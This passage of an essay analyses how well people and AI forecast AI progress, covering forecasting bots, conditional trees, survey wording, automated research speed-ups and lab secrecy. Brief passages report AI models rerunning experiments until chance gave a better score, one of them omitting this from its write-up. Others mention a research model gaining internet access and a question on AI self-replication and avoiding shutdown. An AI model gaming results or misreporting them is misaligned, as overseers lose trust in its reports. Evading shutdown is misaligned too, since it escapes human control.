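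Still, there are several reasons to expect AI forecasters to make the same mistake as humans, starting with their instructions. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus writes that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sound advice for most of the site's questions, about two-thirds of which resolve no. But a model that follows it on a question about maths benchmarks may start from the current score when it should start from the current rate of improvement.

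Checking everything against historical base rates, the strength that de Neufville describes, also helps less where the base rates are poor. And a model's information about what AI can do is out of date. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a model whose training data ended a year ago would underestimate current time horizons by about a factor of ten unless it looked them up. Finally, systems that anchor on a market price inherit the crowd's errors. If the crowd says 5%, a review step like Cassi's will tend to pull a bolder forecast towards that number.

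The tournaments can't yet show how much these problems matter. ForecastBench's data questions draw on armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia, so they contain little about AI capability. Metaculus includes AI as a topic, but it reported its spring scores by question type, not by subject. A breakdown by subject wouldn't help much. If ten of the 99 shared questions had been about AI, the margin of error on the bots' score for those ten would have been more than 11 points either way, compared with 3.6 for all 99.

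Many of the AI questions in these tournaments are about what companies and governments will do. Examples include whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March 2026 and whether the US government would be treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 1 May (it was). Ordinary forecasting skill probably helps with questions like these, but it is much less certain to help predict what next year's models will be able to do.

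That kind of forecast requires some sense of which research will succeed, and models may not have it. When models designed AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, though designing a study is a different task from predicting its result.

Some of these faults should be easy to fix. A developer could run the same system on the same open questions with two prompts, one defining the status quo as today's level of capability and the other as today's rate of progress, and see which scores better. The system can start afresh with each prompt, without the habits a person would carry from one attempt to the next. ForecastBench's planned quantile questions, which ask for a range of values instead of yes or no, would also help. Human forecasters' clearest fault on AI has been giving ranges that were too narrow, and yes-or-no questions are a poor way to test whether AI forecasters do the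 same.

### What would happen if

People who make decisions about AI usually want conditional forecasts, such as how likely a serious accident is if a law passes compared with if it fails. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, another forecasting company, already offer them.

About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander's impression is that the AI of the time didn't fully understand the concept. When asked for the chance of B if A happens, for instance, it might give the chance that both happen. If A has a 40% chance and B has a 60% chance given A, it would answer 24% instead of 60%. The specialists he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think AI still does worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new benchmark, with results expected in a few months. Progress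 is slow to measure because an answer can be scored only if the condition comes true.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead, because it doesn't separate causation from correlation. Suppose a company might pause training its new model, and a pause would halve the risk of an accident. The model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The company pauses 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is safe. Without a pause, a dangerous model causes an accident 30% of the time and a safe one 1% of the time.

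The correct conditional forecasts are then a 12.1% chance of an accident if the company pauses and 2.5% if it doesn't. The forecast is higher with a pause only because companies mostly pause when something is wrong. If the company always paused, whatever it found, the risk would be 3.4%, compared with 6.8% if it never did. A regulator considering requiring a pause needs the second pair of numbers.

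Forecasters can get from the first pair to the second by adding the missing facts as further conditions and comparing pausing with not pausing when the model is equally dangerous. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations. Alexander notes that it would be crazy to ask people for that many forecasts, but that asking an AI would only cost somewhat more. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the important fact isn't among the ten, and companies may not disclose their reasons for pausing.

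Nobody can rerun real events to check a causal forecast, so the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. They can then compare the range of outcomes with and without the change, and score ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts of the same game.

They will need many replays, because if a decision raises a player's chance of winning from 40% to 46%, it takes about 540 games of each version before the difference reaches two standard errors. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the gaps between the three kinds of forecast should differ between the two. That assumption seems reasonable for testing whether AI forecasters understand what a causal question is. But a game's rules stay fixed, so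 a good result wouldn't show that the forecasters know what drives AI progress.

### Many copies of one model

AI companies can easily run the same forecaster a thousand times, but pooling those forecasts helps less than pooling forecasts from a thousand people. People's mistakes partly cancel out, while copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

The formula for the effective number of independent questions also works for forecasters. Suppose the correlation between errors is 0.3 among eight people and 0.8 among eight copies of a model (both figures are invented). The people are then equivalent to 2.6 independent forecasters and the copies to 1.2. Even a thousand copies are equivalent to only 1.25. Extra runs remove errors specific to one run, such as missing an article, and eight runs are enough to remove most of them.

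The Metaculus results fit this pattern. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals by itself, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse. In summer, all 274 bots pooled together scored −12.08. Independent mistakes by the weaker bots would have largely cancelled out in so large a group, so those bots must have erred in the same direction, perhaps just by staying too close to 50%. More than 60 of the bots in the spring tournament were Metaculus's own and shared a single prompt.

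The best bots may not be very independent of one another either. In a Metaculus survey of bot builders, nine of the top ten respondents from outside the company used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. The builder of the highest-placed open-source bot uses Grok alongside other models because its errors overlap less with theirs. Even bots that use different models can read the same news and look up the same market prices.

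Pooling can't remove a mistake that every run shares, such as a belief that AI progress is about to slow down. If every run puts the chance of an AI breakthrough near 5%, the average will be near 5% too. Recalibration could even make the error worse, because builders fit the formula mostly to ordinary questions, where more extreme forecasts may well have been more accurate. With the values used earlier, recalibration would have turned the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem into about 1%.

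## Smaller questions that forecasters can answer

Forecasters can build a track record by predicting events that would make human-level AI seem nearer or further off, which they can't do by predicting its arrival. A useful question of this kind resolves within a few years, and its answer would change the forecast for human-level AI. Many questions about AI resolve soon but wouldn't change that forecast.

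### The expected shift

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of some AI disaster at 10%, and there is a 20% chance that a particular warning sign will appear by 2028. If it appears, the forecaster will raise the risk to 30%, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 5%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two figures have to average to the original 10%: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

The estimate therefore has a 20% chance of rising by 20 points and an 80% chance of falling by 5, so the average size of the shift is 8 points (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5). That is large, because even learning for certain whether the disaster will happen would shift the estimate by only 18 points on average (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10).

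Dramatic signs often do worse on this measure than likely ones. If a sign would raise the estimated risk from 10% to 90% but has only a 1% chance of appearing, the expected shift is 1.6 points, because the sign will almost certainly not appear and its absence would lower the estimate only to 9.2%.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a less intuitive measure. It is how much the answer to a small question would improve a forecaster's expected logarithmic score on the large one, as a percentage of the improvement from knowing the large question's outcome. The 20% warning sign is worth about 14% on this scale, even though 8 points is 44% of 18. Small questions with low percentages in the institute's results are therefore more informative than they look.

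### Interviews that produce questions

The study's large question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for a probability of extinction, then for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They repeated this for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, each time assuming that the earlier events had happened. The result is a conditional tree, a branching diagram of events with a probability on each branch.

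Most interviewees gave ideas rather than finished questions, and staff turned these into 75 questions with resolution criteria. One idea was that AI systems might shut people out of ordinary life. The finished question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It also lists several similar conditions.

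Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction, then spent about a minute rating each question. The researchers used these ratings, among other criteria, to choose a short list for more careful forecasts. The superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were on average 11 times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance. Two popular questions, about AI-made films and language models playing chess, scored 0.00% of the maximum.

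The comparison is somewhat biased in the method's favor, because the same superforecasters had helped to choose the interview questions, whereas the popular ones were selected by their number of users. The researchers also included two randomly chosen interview questions from the low-ranked half, and these came 13th and 20th out of 23. The question about shutting people out of ordinary life ranked first for 2030, partly because one person rated it very highly. Without that question, the interview questions still have roughly a sevenfold lead, based on the published averages.

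That top question scored only 3.55%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would score about the same if its occurrence raised a 10% risk to 20% and its absence lowered the risk to 7.5%. The second-best question for 2030, at 1.68%, was whether revenue from deep learning (the technique behind today's AI) would double every two years. So an ordinary financial measure can be among the better indicators, at least for sceptics.

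A separate group of 11 experts, who were much more worried, found the later questions far more informative than those for 2030 (5.9% against 0.63%), which is a drawback for anyone who wants answers soon. It is also unclear whether people will change their minds as they predicted, and the institute can't check this until the questions start to resolve.

The method takes a lot of work, and experts who were happy to be interviewed were much less willing to rate questions afterwards. AI could do some of this work. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a 13-stage automated system that turns research papers into yes-or-no questions and forecasts them. It filters questions for importance, but answering an important question doesn't necessarily help a forecaster much with a larger one.

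### Why the worried and the unworried still disagree

Small questions can also show where a disagreement comes from. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's eight-week collaboration in 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and in moderated calls, and they and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes.

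By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years) fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public responded to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

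The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a typical pair. The concerned member of the pair started at 22.9% and would go to 30.5% on a yes and 19.4% on a no. The sceptic would stay at about 0.2% either way. A yes would therefore widen their gap from 22.7 points to about 30, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The pair's combined chance of a yes was 22%, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the expected gap is 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than before. (A plain weighted average gives 21.7. The published figure seems to apply a percentage from a logarithmic measure.)

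So the pair would come closer mainly if nothing alarming happened. A yes would still raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of a yes. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to be persuaded of much more, because the chance of learning something that raises their estimate to 1% or more can be at most 10%.

The answer to a single question could in principle close nearly the whole gap. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so they will almost agree once they know. No question had this effect for the real participants, which suggests that they mostly disagreed about what would happen after 2030.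 Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (median probabilities of 90% and 88%). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

The answers to several much-discussed questions would not have changed the view of the median member of either group. These questions included whether US economic growth would average 4% or more and whether the government would require testing before AI systems are deployed. The answer to a question about AI solving novel maths problems would have changed both groups' views only slightly. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, but the participants had indicated in advance that such progress would not settle their dispute.

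Each group's best question was about its own side's opinions. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates. Such questions are sensible if trusted peers change their minds only for good reasons, but forecasters still wouldn't know what those reasons might be.

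### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

If the most accurate forecasters shared a view of long-run risk, outsiders would have a reason to adopt it. After 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, its organisers compared forecasters' accuracy on them with their estimates of various long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

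This is discouraging for the plan of trusting whoever does best on short-term questions, but the test is not very sensitive. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. Luck also makes accuracy scores based on only 38 questions less reliable. If luck accounted for half the variation in the scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14. The test would probably have detected a strong link, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

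The result also concerns catastrophes, and the smaller questions covered climate technology and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Skill at forecasting AI benchmarks might be more relevant to predicting when human-level AI will arrive than to estimating the chance that it kills everyone. The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a better test, over horizons closer to eight years.

### Putting the answers back together

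Small forecasts can also be used as inputs to a model. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the results of putting the XPT superforecasters' answers into Cotra's biological anchors model. The first two rows of the table give the chance that somebody can afford enough computation to train transformative AI. The third gives the superforecasters' answer to a different question, whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists.

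| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model with her inputs | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 61% |
| Superforecasters on Bostrom affirming AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

The answers to these smaller questions more than halved the model's figure for 2050. But *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* notes that the XPT forecasts leave out how much computation transformative AI would need, which is a very important driver of the result. The researchers kept Cotra's estimates for that.

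A different model can therefore give a very different date. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses scaling laws instead of biology to estimate the computation needed for transformative AI. With inputs that continue historical trends, it gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median date of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch AI's staff don't necessarily believe those figures, but the figures show that good forecasts of a model's inputs can't make up for a bad assumption about how to combine them.

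The close agreement between the second and third rows is less reassuring than it looks. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was only 13%, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, which is inconsistent because the longer period includes the shorter one.

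### Which questions are worth asking

The record of past forecasts suggests that some small questions about AI are much easier to answer than others.

| Question | Data available | How clearly it resolves | Usual error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Past scores on many tests | Clearly, unless the test changes or scores near the maximum | Too low | Useful about a year ahead |
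| Computing power and spending | Chip prices, training runs, investment | Fairly clearly, where companies publish figures | Mixed | Useful a few years ahead, with wide ranges |
| AI companies' revenue | Company statements and press reports | Fairly clearly, if the question defines revenue | Too low since 2025 | Useful, but allow for very fast growth |
| Workplace use | A few years of surveys | Depends on the survey's wording | Slightly too low, on a short record | Useful if the same survey continues |
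| A model crossing its developer's risk threshold | A handful of cases | Clearly once announced, though the company decides | Too few cases to tell | Partly a forecast of company policy |
| Speed-up of AI research | A few rough estimates | Poorly, without an agreed measure | Unknown | Very informative, but needs better data |
| Arrival of human-level AI | No past cases | Poorly, because definitions differ | Unknown | A wide range of dates at best |

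Benchmark scores are the easiest to forecast, but they may not help much with the larger question, as the AI Digest survey showed.

A question about the speed of AI research would probably help much more. In the earlier invented example, a company had a 40% chance of automating most of its AI research by 2028. If it did, the chance of human-level AI by 2030 would rise from 30% to 60%, and if it didn't, the chance would fall to 10%. The expected shift is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20, or 24 points, three times as large as for the warning sign. Small questions may therefore be more useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive than the extinction studies suggest, because they can resolve just before it arrives and concern one of its likely causes.

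Questions about risk thresholds fall in between. A company's announcement settles whether its model has crossed a threshold, but the company also sets the threshold, runs the tests and can change its rules. A forecaster who thinks a model will be dangerous enough to cross the threshold still has to predict whether its developer will say it has.

### Slow, moderate or rapid

A forecaster with a sensible opinion about AI can still give a misleading answer if the question is badly worded. In LEAP's first survey, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

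In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a model predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote, his chance of winning the election could be 70% or 90%.

titotal worked out how much this could matter. The report had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
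- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" as its most common answer?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

A forecaster might think that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their answer to the second question should then be 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). They might also expect about 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Because the institute scores squared errors, their best answer to the third question is then about 35%. It would be 20% if the institute scored absolute errors.

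The calculation can also be done in reverse. If the experts had made those assumptions and answered exactly what the institute asked, an answer of 23% would imply only about a 5% chance of rapid progress. They probably didn't all do that, so it's unclear exactly what the 23% means. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted to answering the first question by mistake, and the description of the scenarios ran to three and a half pages with no reminder at the end.

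By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its announcement, which now give 23% as the expected share of panelists. It argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which rested on several kinds of evidence. titotal accepted that, but noted that the question was one of the few about AI progress in general, so readers were especially likely to quote it.

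Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents could not choose a scenario with less progress. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the phrase "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that more scenarios would have made the survey harder to answer.

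Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's level by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. That looks far too low now, at least for software, since METR's time horizons on checkable tasks are well above eight hours. But the survey should have included an option for little or no progress, because respondents' idea of "slow" may shift towards whichever scenario is labelled slow. Wording can have especially large effects on estimates of small probabilities. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events.

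### When a panel decides

The institute asked about panelists' votes because it wanted a question it could score. No official statistic will show whether AI progress was rapid, but the institute can count votes in 2030. LEAP's AGI forecast similarly depends on whether more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a standing "resolution council" to settle questions that no other source can settle.

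A panel is probably better than one judge. The XPT's AGI question depends on Bostrom alone, who might change his definition or never make a clear statement. But panelists can disagree even about what AI can do today, so the result of a vote in 2030 may depend as much on who is on the panel as on what AI can do by then. Murphy reported that in 2025 some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while Bouchard thought it was at least years away.

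Forecasters then have to predict the judges as well as the technology. Ezra Karger, another of the institute's researchers, sees this as an advantage, because even a panelist who would call any outcome rapid can make a useful forecast of what colleagues will say. titotal replies that one number can't separate a forecaster's beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel. A forecast of 50% might come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal would ask forecasters directly for the chance of each scenario, then add scored questions about how the panel will vote.

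The choice of judges can create an apparent crux. One question in the 2023 collaboration was whether experts chosen by the concerned group would judge that there was a theoretical solution to AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) by 2030. A yes would have cut the median concerned participant's risk estimate from 25% to 2% but left the median sceptic's unchanged, possibly because sceptics didn't trust the other side's judges.

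For questions about 2050 or 2100, even waiting for a panel takes too long. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, which rewards top forecasters for predicting one another's current judgements. The XPT used this method for its long-run questions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says the organisers were testing whether people who predict others' forecasts well also make reliable long-range forecasts.

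That remains to be shown, and the method can reward forecasters for hiding their real views. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is 40% but expects the others' median to be 3%. Answering 3% will earn the better score, even if the forecaster is right about the risk. The group may then appear to agree because its members are good at guessing each other's answers.

Question writers can reduce these problems by involving both sides of a dispute in choosing the judges and the voting rule in advance. They can also give the panel narrower questions, such as whether an AI completed a particular project without help. Judges with very different views of AI progress may still agree on the answer.

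## What trends leave out: automated research, secrecy and politics

Extending a trend works only while its causes stay the same, and in AI several are changing. AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. Companies keep their strongest models to themselves, so outsiders see progress late. Executives and governments have also begun to decide how fast the work should go.

### When AI speeds up AI research

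Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every four months. It then doubles three times a year, which is 8-fold growth. If AI helps research go 1.5 times as fast, the measure doubles 4.5 times a year, which is about 23-fold growth.

Forecasters can easily count the speed-up from AI-assisted research twice. METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, 3.6 months, comes from a period when AI was already helping researchers, so the trend includes some of that speed-up. Progress will be faster than the trend only if the speed-up keeps growing.

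In a hypothetical model, the first doubling takes four months, and each doubling makes research a fixed percentage faster, so each takes less time than the last.

| Research speed gained with each doubling | Growth after one year | Growth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 5% | 9-fold | 120-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 310-fold |
| 15% | 12-fold | 1,900-fold |

After one year the four cases are hard to tell apart, because METR's estimate for a single model can be off by a factor of two. After two years the last is about 30 times the first. Forecasters may therefore not see clear evidence of feedback until much of the resulting growth has happened. Mowshowitz (2026) also warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can move the dates dramatically.

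At 10% per doubling, the model reaches infinite ability after 44 months, so something has to slow the process before then. The obvious candidate is a shortage of computing power, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and AI labour doesn't quickly supply more chips. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) works through a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which making every researcher seven times faster makes overall progress only about 1.6 times faster.

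LEAP asked its panel about this feedback in late 2025, and the median forecasts look like steady growth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, doubling about every four and a half years. Superforecasters expected 86. The median expert also expected top AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by 2030. A company that had replaced most of its researchers with AI would presumably be worth far more per employee. The panel gave only a 5% chance that three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2027.

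But the medians hide a lot of disagreement. The median expert gave a 25% chance that value per employee would reach $21 million in 2026, which is above the central forecast for 2030. The panel's coding forecast from the same survey was out of date almost at once, but a commenter under the institute's post pointed out that the jump was smaller than it sounded, from three of the 15 problems solved by four earlier models combined to five solved by GPT-5.2.

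### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence of feedback so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's AI is improving at about twice its former rate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing budgets, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the former rate depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models.

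Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's central figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This surprised them. Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt "somewhat more confident" after improving their model. Even the most aggressive version of that model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

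They had already admitted in August that forecasting from METR's public time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. In November they tried several other ways to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning an AI that would let a company do without its human researchers.

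| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

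The dates are close together, but they could easily all be wrong in the same direction, because the methods rely heavily on one company's data from a short period. Lifland and his co-authors couldn't reach strong conclusions about why the August model had failed. To reach even odds on a 1.7-fold speed-up, a forecaster who had fully trusted that model would need evidence 24 times more likely under that speed-up than under a smaller one. METR's estimate is probably weaker evidence than that, given its range. The estimate is more convincing if the August model was never very trustworthy, but then the same model, filtered to fit the estimate, doesn't deserve much trust either.

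Tadepalli thinks people have changed their minds too quickly. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling that compute relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that staff report, which reached 12-fold in informal polls at Anthropic in October. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. Combining that speed-up with the 1.24 from experiments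 gives about 1.4, the same as METR's figure with other companies' models included, though the match may be a coincidence. The 1.3 underestimates the total benefit from AI because OpenAI's question leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing.

Direct tests of AI as a researcher have produced less impressive results than METR's estimate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. The models had to invent a training method as good as one that humans had published too recently for the models to have seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Sol left this out of its write-up.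 Two newer models that probably knew the human method did not fully match it either.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, and argues that most evaluations cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results. This doesn't contradict METR, because an AI that can't run a research project can still speed up the people who do. But it is evidence against a superhuman AI researcher arriving in early 2027, since that milestone requires AI to replace those people. Owen and Bye also say, however, that progress has been exceptionally fast, and their experiment covers only one invention.

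Automated AI research might not lead directly to AI that beats experts at everything. Tadepalli points out that people who forecast late dates for such AI often expect progress in other fields to wait for data that AI research can't produce, and METR's assessment has no bearing on that. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, so even people who take the same estimate seriously disagree about what follows from it.

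### Forecasting from old models

Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons for public models, but the companies have stronger ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who describe the unreleased models as far more powerful than anything either company has released. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Outsiders saw the proofs but couldn't test the models.

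A constant delay would be easy to allow for. If companies' internal models were always six months ahead of their public ones, a forecaster could move the dates on the public trend six months earlier. At METR's latest doubling time, a six-month lead would make internal time horizons about three times the published ones.

A growing delay is worse because it hides a change in the pace of progress. Suppose the lead of companies' internal models over public ones grows from three months to nine over a year. Public models make 12 months of progress in that time, while internal ones make 18 months' worth, or 50% more. Feedback might also look like this from outside, since the companies would be using their best models to build the next ones.

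Mills reports that employees at both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do so, the public trend could flatten while AI keeps improving, and a forecaster who didn't know why might conclude that progress had stalled. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to be on sale, so a company could have human-level AI for years without LEAP's question resolving yes. The AI Futures Project's milestones don't have this requirement, but outsiders may not be able to tell when a company has reached them.

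Company statements fill only part of the gap. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A forecaster relying on the public statement could reasonably have guessed that the speed-up was many months away from reaching two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models in July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

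Outside inspection helps, but readers have to trust the inspector. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to hide research methods, but a weaker one for hiding how much faster the work is going. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than 60 tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. If companies published such ratings every quarter, forecasters would have a new trend to extend, and competitors would learn little about how to automate the same tasks.

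Sarma and colleagues see a collective action problem in which no company wants to be the first to publish figures that might worry regulators or help rivals. They suggest voluntary industry commitments or agreements arranged by governments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a related complaint that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute.

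With full disclosure, forecasters would know where AI is now, which is worth several months of warning when time horizons grow tenfold a year, but they still wouldn't know whether the speed-up will continue. Some of the uncertainty exists inside the companies too. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it. Mowshowitz thinks people were wrong to wait for METR, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this pace in public. If he is right, disbelief was a larger problem than secrecy.

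### Pauses and waiting periods

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic has also slowed some training to improve safety, according to Cotra, and a spokesperson told Mills that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

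An 11-day halt hardly changes a forecast, but a regular wait could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. If human-level AI is four such models away, the waits add up to between eight and 12 months. They matter most if each model greatly speeds up work on the next. Without a rule, each generation might then arrive sooner than the last, but a 90-day wait would limit this feedback to about four rounds a year. A law requiring such waits would delay human-level AI and make its date easier to forecast, because it would rule out some of the fastest scenarios. Forecasters would first have to predict whether the law will pass and whether companies will obey it.

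The AI Futures Project's dates assume that no substantial deliberate slowdown happens, so they are conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown, and that a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The overall chance is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%. Someone who quotes the 60% without its condition overstates the overall chance by 20 percentage points.

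If a slowdown happens, nobody can score the 60% forecast. Unless the forecaster has defined "substantial" in advance, almost any delay might serve as an excuse not to score it. OpenAI's 11-day delay presumably isn't substantial, but a year of 90-day waits might be.

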